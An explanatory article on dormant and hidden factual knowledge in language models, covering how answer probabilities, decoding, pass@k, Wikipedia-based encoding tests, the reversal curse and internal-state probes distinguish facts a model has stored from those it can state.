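# Dormant knowledge in language models: what prompts can bring out, and how that differs from recovering latent memories

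## How a language model answers from its weights

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns many facts, such as who wrote a given book, where a museum stands, or which company makes a bus. Dormant knowledge is any such fact that the model does not state when asked directly but does reproduce in another setting that does not contain the answer. Rewording the question, letting the model write out some reasoning first, or training it a little further may bring the fact out.

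*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly answer where Oasis first played but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. Someone who saw only the failed answer might conclude that the model had never learned the fact.

A model that never learned a fact needs more training text or a larger network, while one that learned it but fails to produce it may only need a better prompt or some further training in answering. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the model had learned the fact, since the prompt may have contained it, and a model given many tries will sometimes be right by luck. Telling these cases apart takes some understanding of how a model gets from a question to an answer.

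### Weights and prompts

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the network turns input into output. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes how training sets them. The model processes real text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss at that point is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

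A language model learns facts from its training text, without anyone entering them one by one. If the text often names Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own*, training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights to make her name a likely continuation. At this level of description, learning the fact is only this adjustment. Developers then usually train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and on people's preferences between responses, which also changes the weights.

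A prompt changes a model's context and activations, but not its weights. Activations are the temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. So if a model answers one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly, both answers drew on the same learned material. The difference comes from the wording, since the successful version may have given the model a better cue or may have contained part of the answer.

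Most chat products place a system prompt before the user's question without showing it to the user. The system prompt sets the model's role and tone and can run to well over a thousand words. Even a question asked plainly is therefore asked within some setup, and a careful experiment keeps that setup fixed.

### The probability of an answer

Suppose the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with a cue for the answer. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. "Charles" should get a high probability. The program appends "Charles" to the text and runs the network again, and "Darwin" should then be the most likely token.

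The probability of the whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(a|q) = ∏ P(a_i | q, a_1...a_(i-1))

Here q is the prompt, including the question, a is the answer, and a_i is the answer's i-th token. In a made-up example, if "Charles" has probability 0.9 and "Darwin" has probability 0.98 after "Charles", the full name has probability 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) report a case in *Inside-Out* where a model gave a wrong answer a much higher probability than the correct one. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. This B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012, and the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", almost zero.

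This measure is imperfect because several strings can express the same correct answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and they split the probability between them. Longer answers also score lower because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1, so some researchers correct for length.

The probability a model assigns to a response also only sometimes indicates whether the response is true. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared probability with accuracy across eight ways of generating text and six benchmarks. Within a benchmark, responses with higher probability were often more accurate, but there was no consistent relation among repeated responses to the same prompt. The second result is more relevant here because someone looking for a dormant fact is usually comparing different answers to one question.

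### Choosing the words

A model's output depends on both its token probabilities and the method used to choose from them. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so the same prompt to the same model always gives the same text. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so an answer with probability 0.2 appears about one time in five.

The program can adjust sampling with a temperature, τ, by dividing every score by τ before applying softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a four-word vocabulary, the most likely word has probability 0.44 at τ = 1, 0.59 at τ = 0.5, and 0.95 at τ = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely, and the top word has probability 0.27. Changing the temperature keeps the possible next tokens in the same order but changes how often the program picks the unlikely ones.

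Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer because it picks the most probable token at each step, regardless of what can follow. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. If X has two equally likely continuations and Y has only one, each full answer beginning with X has probability 0.3 and the one beginning with Y has 0.4, but greedy decoding still starts with X. Gekhman and colleagues saw a modest effect of this kind in *Inside-Out*. Across three models, greedy decoding answered 21.2% of their questions correctly, and picking the most probable of about 1,000 sampled answers raised that to 22.3%.

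### One fact under two prompts

In a toy example with invented numbers, a question has a one-token correct answer. Under prompt A, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.2 and a particular wrong answer 0.5. Under prompt B, with the same weights, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6.

The model could already produce the correct answer under prompt A, and prompt B made that answer the most likely one. Greedy decoding hides this because prompt A fails every time and prompt B succeeds every time, which makes it look as though B added the fact to the model or switched on access to it. With repeated sampling, each independent sample under prompt A has a 0.2 chance of being correct, so the chance that at least one of ten is correct is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89.

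Researchers call this quantity pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent try at a question succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark score averages this over all the questions. The table adds a third case, in which the correct answer has a very low probability.

| Probability of the correct answer on one try | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
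|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (prompt B) | 0.60 | over 0.999 | nearly 1 |
| 0.2 (prompt A) | 0.20 | 0.89 | nearly 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

In experiments p is unknown, and using the observed success rate in its place gives a result that is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplied the usual correction. Given n samples, c of them correct, the correction calculates the probability that k samples drawn without replacement would all be wrong, and subtracts it from 1. With 4 correct answers out of 20, this estimate of pass@10 is about 0.96, while the naive formula gives 0.89.

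The larger problem is that a high pass@k may reflect lucky guesses rather than knowledge. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pass@k* that if a model has any chance of answering correctly on each try, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. One of their mathematics test sets had only 30 possible answers, and an ordinary model solved every problem when given 8,192 tries at each. Blind guessing among 30 equally likely answers would succeed 97% of the time within 100 tries. They prefer to measure the share of questions a model gets right at least a certain percentage of the time, such as 20% or 80%. For factual questions, the risk of lucky guesses depends on the range of plausible answers. An obscure person's spouse is much harder to guess than a year or a nationality, so a correct answer is much better evidence that the model learned something.

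*Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work on the language models of that period, found that changing a prompt's syntax, even without changing its meaning, could change a model's predictions, so estimates of what the model knew varied with the wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. That gap is in general task performance, not recall of facts, and the model dates from 2023, but a move from 0.2 to 0.6 is plausible.

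### Inside the network, and further training

A model's output is only the last stage of its computation. On the way there, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for each token, and these lists are the model's internal states. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some piece of information from them. The one in *Inside-Out* takes the internal state that results when the model processes a question together with a proposed answer, and it outputs a probability that the answer is correct. The language model itself stays untouched. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on a separate set of about 2,000 questions, since a probe trained on the test facts might simply have learned them itself. (In older work, including the survey by Youssef and colleagues, "probing" also covers the plain practice of querying a model with prompts.)

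Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data, which changes some or all of its weights. This makes the results harder to interpret than those of a prompt. If a fine-tuned model answers a question it used to miss, the new data may have taught it the fact, or may have made a fact the model already knew easier to produce.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is text that comes before the final answer. The trace doesn't change the weights, but its tokens join the context, so the model computes the answer's probability given both the question and the trace. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) use models whose reasoning a user can turn on or off. The weights are identical in both modes, so any difference in the answers comes from the reasoning mode and not from extra training.

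### With the book closed

This section concerns parametric knowledge, which is what a model can say from its weights alone. Closed-book questions test this knowledge because the model has no search tool or reference text. In retrieval-augmented generation, which Jurafsky and Martin cover in a later chapter, a search system finds relevant documents and the model writes its answer with those documents in the prompt. A correct answer produced that way may reveal nothing about what the weights hold.

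A model can score much lower when it answers from its weights alone than when it can search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on one set of questions closed-book and on another with a search tool. GPT-5 scored 55.8% closed-book and 77.7% with search, while the smaller GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% and 67.9%. These are 2025 models, and because the two sets contain different questions, the gaps do not measure how much search would help on any one question. A user who sees only the answers from a product with built-in search has little way of judging what the model could have answered without it.

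### Two meanings of "switch"

People often describe a successful prompt as switching a fact on, and the phrase covers two different events.

In one case, the model did not express the fact at first. It either declined to answer or spread its probability over many low-probability answers, and a new prompt made the correct answer the most probable. The idea of dormant knowledge refers to this case.

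In the other case, the model had learned two competing answers, and the prompt changed which one it gave. The Volvo B58 looks like an example. "BMW" was not a random error, since BMW does make something called a B58, and mentioning buses in the question would probably have shifted some probability towards Volvo. The same thing happens with names shared by several people and offices that have had several holders. In these cases the model was already giving an answer it had learned, but not the right one for the question. A prompt can also move the model from a correct answer to a popular mistake.

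A rise in probability from 0.2 to 0.6 looks the same in both events, so telling them apart requires seeing where the added 0.4 came from. Neither event requires anything like a physical switch in the network. Probabilities shift by degrees, and the change looks all-or-nothing largely because the reader sees only a single greedy answer.

### Where a correct answer comes from

A correct answer can have four origins. The model may have recalled it, which means producing a fact that its training had encoded. (What counts as encoding needs a stricter test, but a rough version is that the model can complete the fact in text like that from which it learned it.)

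The answer may instead have been in the prompt, or in the data for a later round of fine-tuning. A supplied answer can be easy to miss. In the B58 example, "Volvo" was the only correct answer that appeared in 1,000 samples, and Gekhman and colleagues suspect it appeared because the question contains the word.

The model may instead have inferred the answer. For example, its training data may never state which country a chemist was born in, but if the model has learned the chemist's home town and which country that town is in, it can combine the two. Because of this possibility, Calderon and colleagues turn reasoning off whenever they test whether a model has encoded a fact.

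Finally, the answer may be a guess. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how often guesses can succeed. They wrote questions about events that happened after the release of OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. They kept only the questions that three sizes of the model each failed in all 11 open-ended attempts. When they offered the same questions as multiple choice, the smallest model chose correctly about a third of the time, and the largest about 44%. The models could hardly have recalled these answers. Perhaps some options were easy to rule out, and the models otherwise chose correctly by luck.

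## What it means for a model to hold a fact it does not state

In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished a dispositional belief, which a person already holds without having it in mind, from a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form a belief when the question comes up. Most adults have a dispositional belief that 7 + 5 = 12, which they have held since childhood and hardly ever think about. Few have ever considered 245 + 382, but they have a disposition to believe that it is 627, because if someone asks, they will work out the answer and believe it from then on.

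A fact that a language model does not state may be one it has already learned or one it would have to work out. Dormant knowledge covers only the first kind.

The line between believing something and merely being able to derive it is blurry even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of someone who believes that there are eight planets and so also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Nobody stores all of these beliefs separately. Philosophers often count them as implicit because the person can derive them quickly, but quickness is a matter of degree.

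Failing to answer doesn't settle whether a model holds a fact, either. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, discuss Kate, a student who has memorised the year Queen Elizabeth died. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, Kate panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", believing that she is guessing. Rose and Schaffer argue that she had the belief all along and that panic masked it, much as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. The date is still in her memory, which is presumably why she guessed correctly.

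A model that fails to answer a plain question correctly may be in a similar position. But we know from the story that Kate memorised the date, whereas outsiders can rarely check what text a commercial model was trained on. Even if they could, finding a fact in that text would not prove that the model learned it.

Researchers can look for evidence of learning without deciding whether models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model could store the relevant information in internal states that are not states of knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that models can have tacit knowledge, in a technical sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. The definitions below concern only what a model does.

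### A passage that stops before the answer

Calderon and colleagues test whether a model has learned a fact by putting it in conditions like those of its training. They give the model the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the fact, and ask it to continue. One passage says that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money in Glasgow in 1985, and ends with the words "along with bassist". The model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson.

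A chat model might continue the passage sensibly without naming the bassist, so a second version of the task follows the same passage with a direct question asking for the name. Neither version contains the answer.

The model answers each question eight times at temperature 1, and a second language model marks the answers. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct answers and non-answers drop out, so three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four of these others give a grade of 0.75.

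Let E_f be the two passage tasks for a fact f, and Q_f the four ordinary questions about it. The definitions are then:

- The model encodes f if g(q) > 0.5 for some q in E_f.
- The model knows f if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q_f.

Two of the ordinary questions are direct, meaning they ask for the item that comes later in the Wikipedia text (who was the bassist?). The other two are reverse questions, which ask for the earlier item (which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again?). In each pair, one question is close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is more conversational.

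We say "some" because a single correct answer, when the prompt doesn't contain it, is evidence that the model learned the fact, and "every" because a model that really knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is worded.

This choice does make sampling noise widen the gap between the two measures. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60% on each of the four ordinary questions, so it should count as knowing the fact. With eight samples per question, it has about a 59% chance of a grade above 0.5 on each one, and it passes all four only about 12% of the time. On the passage tasks, noise helps the model because passing either one is enough. With a true rate of 40% on both, it would still pass about 32% of the time.

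Such borderline cases seem to matter little for encoding. Calderon and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.99, which in effect requires every gradable answer to a passage task to be correct. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, though stricter thresholds increased the relative weight of recall failures.

A fact is dormant for a given model and plain question if the model encodes the fact but scores 0.5 or lower on that question with reasoning turned off. The same fact can therefore be dormant for one question and not for another. The model may also state a dormant fact some of the time, since three correct answers in eight still count as a failure.

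### Five profiles

Calderon and colleagues sort facts into five profiles, based on whether the model encodes them and whether it knows them with reasoning off or on.

- Encoding failure: the model neither encodes nor knows the fact.
- Recall failure: it encodes the fact but does not know it, even with reasoning.
- Recall with reasoning: it encodes the fact and knows it only with reasoning on.
- Direct recall: it encodes the fact and knows it with reasoning off.
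- Inference without encoding: it fails the passage tasks but knows the fact once reasoning is on.

The last profile mainly covers answers that a model infers. The passage tasks run with reasoning off because of such answers. A model that never learned where Oasis first played might infer that it was the Boardwalk, because it recalls that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. In Audi's terms, that is closer to a disposition to believe.

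No profile covers facts that a model knows without reasoning but does not encode. Fewer than 0.5% of facts in each model fell into this group, which suggests that the passage tasks rarely miss a fact the model can state reliably.

### Building the test

To fill in these profiles, Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts. Six are the passage tasks and ordinary questions already described. The other four are multiple-choice versions of the ordinary questions, which test what Calderon and colleagues call recognition, the ability to pick out the correct answer from several alternatives.

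Calderon and colleagues started from 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, do most of the work of choosing facts and writing questions. It proposed 33,709 answers, of which 12,031 remained after checks for uniqueness and difficulty. The researchers then sampled 5,000 of these and dropped any fact for which even one question looked ambiguous or had several answers on the web.

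They also inspected by hand 237 facts for which four strong models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 as faulty. They then checked 50 facts that three of the four models had missed and found 3 errors. So a few of the apparent recall failures are probably due to bad questions. The automatic marking looks sound, since a grader built on GPT-5 agreed with theirs on 98.2% of 4,160 answers.

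The study covered 13 models from Google and OpenAI and about 4.5 million answers. The table gives the profiles for six of the models, as percentages of facts.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with reasoning | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
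| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Facts that a model encoded but did not know directly, which are the two middle groups (recall failure and recall with reasoning), made up 26% of all facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. With reasoning on, the models still could not recall 11% and 12%, respectively.

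Those figures are higher than the share of facts that would be dormant for any one question, because a model has to pass all four questions to count as knowing a fact. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. A user who asked GPT-5 only the direct questions would therefore find roughly one in six encoded facts dormant, compared with about one in three when all four answers are required.

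The model gives many of these facts in answer to some questions but not others, so it seems forced to say either that the model has them or that it lacks them. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* argues that people also have such "in-between" beliefs, which neither description quite fits. For models, reporting the grade on each question avoids the problem.

In the results for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, larger models recall much more of what they encode. The 1B model (one billion weights) directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, the 4B model 24%, the 12B model 37% and the 27B model 47%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves what it stores more than what it can recall. Errors do shift from encoding failures to recall failures as models grow, but this is partly because larger models have encoded many more facts that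 they can fail to recall.

### Rare facts

Earlier researchers found that language models do badly on obscure facts and usually attributed this to limited capacity. Calderon and colleagues revisited the problem by comparing facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth.

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. The recall gap was also much larger than the encoding gap in nine other models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models. The 4B model, for example, had a large encoding gap. Small models seem to lack many rare facts, while large ones more often encode them but fail to recall them.

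Page views only approximate how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) argues that a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how many training documents state that specific fact and attach it to the right name, and that page views track this number better than measures such as citation counts do, though still only partly. It also found that models memorise some details, such as publication years, far better when other documents repeat them than when they appear only on the subject's own page.

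This may explain the recall gap. If a fact appears mainly in one paragraph and its copies, the training data presents it mostly in one wording, after the same sentences. Including those sentences in the prompt may bring out the fact when a bare question does not. A popular fact appears in many wordings, some of which probably resemble the question. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but it fits both sets of results.

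### Questions asked backwards

A model can also learn a fact in one direction and fail to give it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their main experiment, in which they fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, whom the models could not have learned about elsewhere. Some sentences put the name before the description, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first.

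When a model was trained on a fact only in the form "A is B" and then prompted with "B is", it was no more likely to produce the right name than random words. With such prompts, nothing in the output probabilities, even those of lower-ranked answers, showed that the model had learned the fact.

Real training data reduces the reversal curse, because a common fact will appear in both orders somewhere, but doesn't remove it. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that words and facts vary so much in frequency that the curse persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens. They trained models on each text both forwards and in reverse, keeping names intact, and this greatly improved performance on reversed tasks.

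The training method also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learns partly by filling gaps in text. Llama, which learns only to predict the next token, scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

In WikiProfile, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. The gap remained when Calderon and colleagues compared answers of the same type, such as people with people, and when they included facts the model did not encode. Including those facts checks for a possible bias, because the encoding test asks for the same item as the direct questions and could therefore favour them.

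When the questions were multiple-choice, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

A reverse multiple-choice question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed and lists Love and Money among the options. A model that has learned only the forward link, from the band to its bassist, can choose correctly by starting from each listed band and finding which one leads to Paterson. A correct answer therefore shows that the model holds the fact in some form, which is all that dormant knowledge requires, but it does not show that the model has a link from Paterson to the band. It also leaves open whether a better prompt could bring out the reverse answer without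 naming the band.

### Wording and reasoning

Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions in Wikipedia's wording with the conversational versions. None showed a significant effect after they corrected for the number of tests.

This result is consistent with the earlier evidence that models are sensitive to prompts, because the comparison is narrow. Both versions were clear, complete questions that went through the same filters, so the tests did not cover badly written prompts or prompts with extra hints. The tests also compared overall success rates, so the effects could cancel out if one wording helped with some facts and hurt with others. Conversational wording was no worse on average, but results for individual facts may still depend on wording.

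In models trained to reason, turning reasoning on recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the model encoded but did not directly know. For facts the model did not encode, the share was at most about 20%. The difference would probably be smaller if reasoning mostly helped models work out new answers, although a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

For the strongest models, this comparison uses very few unencoded facts. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 of the 2,150 facts, and reasoning recovered about 6 of them. The comparison is more reliable for GPT-5 mini, which failed to encode more than 350. Reasoning recovered 52% of the encoded facts that GPT-5 mini had missed and 19% of the unencoded ones.

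The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning added 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. (Why writing text first should help with a one-step fact is a separate problem.)

### Could the passage give the answer away?

Gemini 3 Pro's 94.5% encoding rate for facts from the least-visited pages is surprisingly high, and the passages might partly explain it. Their median length is 100 words, which is enough to include a lot of related information. For example, a paragraph about a band gives its country, period and other members, and a capable model might infer the missing item from these without having learned it.

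Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter out answers that seemed guessable. They instructed it to reject "Iran" as the next word in a passage that has just given the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz, but to accept "Vincent Price" as the actor who speaks on Michael Jackson's "Thriller", since a reader would have to know that. Gemini may sometimes miss clues that another model could use.

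Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, encoded only 14% of the facts. It should have done well if the passages gave many answers away through simple clues. This is rough evidence against easy guessing, but it is weaker for GPT-5, which has far more background knowledge to combine with the clues.

Turning reasoning off doesn't rule out inference either, because a network can combine facts internally without writing anything down. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) uses the term "implicit beliefs" for propositions that a model reconstructs from other information. In its example, a model combines the facts that fish have gills and that swallows fly as if swimming, and wrongly concludes that swallows are fish. An answer that a model reaches this way is worked out, like 245 + 382, even if it comes out as quickly as a recalled answer like 7 + 5.

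The objection is more serious when the answer is easier to infer. A model could not infer the name Bobby Paterson from other facts about Glasgow bands, so a model that produces it in most of its eight attempts has almost certainly learned it. The passage may well have helped the model recall the name by mentioning his bandmates, but it did not give the model enough to infer it. WikiProfile's answers include names as well as years and places, which are easier to infer.

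A better control would run the same passage tasks on facts from after a model's training, which the model could only infer or guess, as Ye and colleagues did for ordinary questions in *LUMOS*. Without such a control, the study's 95 to 98% is best read as an upper estimate of what these models had stored, though it is probably close for names.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) replaces the long passage with only the first token of the answer, so the model has to produce the rest itself. As a control, it also tries incorrect first tokens that belong to answers of the same type and are about equally likely beforehand. This makes it harder to attribute a success to helpful context, but the prompt now contains part of the answer. With a two-word name, the first token might supply half of it.

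### Is it true by definition?

On this account, a model encodes a fact if some prompt that doesn't contain the answer gets the model to state it. Every dormant fact is encoded by definition, so some prompt must bring it out, and no experiment could show otherwise. Anyone who reports as a discovery that the right prompt can bring out a stored fact is therefore partly restating the definition.

The same is true of dispositions in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that salt can dissolve in water only if there are conditions in which some salt would actually be dissolving. Chemists still have to find out which substances dissolve, in what, and how fast. Researchers studying language models similarly have to find out how many facts are dormant, which facts they are, and which prompts bring them out.

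All of these results could have come out differently. GPT-5 might have directly recalled nearly everything it encoded, or rare facts might have been no harder to recall than popular ones. The result for reasoning is the least circular, because the encoding test does not involve reasoning. The definition did not require reasoning to help more with encoded facts than with unencoded ones, or to help at all.

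The only prompt the definition guarantees will work is the original Wikipedia paragraph, up to the word before the answer. Someone who has that paragraph normally has the answer too. Whether a prompt that a person could write without knowing the answer would also work has to be tested, and switching from Wikipedia's wording to conversational wording did not help on average.

The test can also miss a fact the model has learned. If neither passage task brings the fact out, it counts as an encoding failure, even if a different prompt or a measurement of the model's internal states would have revealed it. Calderon and colleagues relied on behaviour partly because outsiders cannot inspect the internal states of most frontier models, and partly because researchers still disagree about whether such measurements show what a model has stored.

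The percentages apply to one kind of fact. All 2,150 facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to favour as training text, and each links two items in a single step. Models could fail to encode facts from a local newspaper or a specialist manual much more often, and a prompt cannot bring out a fact that the model has not encoded.

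## Facts that can be read inside the network but are missing from its answers

The passage test covers only text that the model writes. Researchers can look for facts that never reach the text by using a probe, the small classifier that reads a model's internal states. A probe might score the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model almost never produces it. Researchers call this hidden knowledge, meaning that a score computed from the internal states ranks answers better than any score computed from the output probabilities.

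A probe may pick out a fact that the model never outputs, so hidden knowledge isn't necessarily dormant knowledge. Saying that a model has hidden knowledge is therefore a stronger claim, and the evidence for it is more indirect.

### Counting pairs

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues wanted to measure internal states and output probabilities on the same scale. They take a list of possible answers to a question, some correct and some wrong, and a method that gives each answer a score. They then pair every correct answer with every wrong one. The measure, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

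K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (number of correct answers × number of wrong answers)

In an example with invented scores, the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The correct answers "Charles Darwin" and "Darwin" score 0.7 and 0.3, and the wrong answers "Alfred Russel Wallace", "Thomas Huxley" and "Charles Lyell" score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except "Darwin" and "Alfred Russel Wallace", so K is 5/6, or about 0.83.

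Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. A K of 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, which Gekhman and colleagues treat as full knowledge of the fact. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a method can reach 1 even if it gives every answer a low score.

They computed K with three external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability of the answer given the question, and the second corrects that probability for the answer's length. For the third, P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer and asked it to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. The score is the probability of "A" when those are the only two options.

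The internal score comes from a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the internal state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. The researchers trained one probe for each layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions.

For the Volvo B58 question, Gekhman and colleagues show two correct and four wrong answers, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The answer probability scores the correct answer higher in three pairs, the length-corrected version in two, and P(True) in five. P(True) gives the correct "Volvo Buses" and the wrong "BMW Group" the same score of 0.98, and a tie counts as a failure. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs. It gives "Volvo Buses" only 0.465, but no wrong answer scores above 0.065.

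### A thousand tries per question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The answer to each question was a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. They chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous.

Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times with random sampling. Another language model marked the answers, and a manual check suggested that 91 to 100% of those it marked correct were correct, depending on the relation. For 64% of questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it to the list.

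The probe's K was higher than that of the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a K of 0.7 compared with 0.5. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

P(True), which is based on asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct, was always the best external score. So the models were better at judging answers than at producing them, and asking them to judge brought out some of what was missing from their own answers. Llama was particularly good at judging answers, which is why its gap was small.

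For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. In about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model had never generated it. If a question had 50 different wrong answers, random scores would put the correct one first about 2% of the time. Counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01 lowers the share from 9% to 7.2%.

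The table shows what would happen if the probe chose the final answer, as percentages of questions answered correctly.

| How the answer was chosen | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Probe's favourite among the samples | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe's favourite, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
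| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe improved on greedy decoding by 12% in relative terms, but this is only 2.5 percentage points and required 1,000 samples per question. The larger gain in the third row cannot be achieved in practice, because adding the reference answer requires already knowing it.

Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe. K counts every pair of answers ranked in the right order, while choosing an answer depends only on which one is ranked first. A large gap in K therefore doesn't mean that many correct answers can be recovered.

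### Correct answers just below the top

Looking at the tokens the model nearly chose takes much less work. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while also giving "Olympia" a high probability. The paper's measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which a token matching the correct answer is among the k most probable. Since Hits@k uses only output probabilities, it measures knowledge that is easier to access than hidden knowledge.

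On questions about the most common entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B answered 9.8% correctly. Its Hits@k was 48.3% for k = 5 and 90.5% for k = 100. (The paper's text gives 57.9% for k = 5, but its detailed results have no figure above 48.3% for this model on DBpedia.)

These numbers probably overstate what the model had learned, because Tao and colleagues count any token that shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "Olympic" would count as a match for "Olympia". Qwen2 1.5B, a very small model, reached 70.8% for k = 100 on the rarest DBpedia entities but answered only 0.6% of those questions correctly. Counting how often the same tokens match wrong answers of the same type would show how many hits are accidental.

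*On the Tip of the Tongue* applies a stricter test to answers of at least two tokens. For each question that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong, it takes the most likely first tokens, up to 95% of the total probability, and has the model complete an answer from each. At least one completion was correct for about 41% of the errors. Some of these successes are probably lucky guesses, as with pass@k, but the model had to produce a whole answer.

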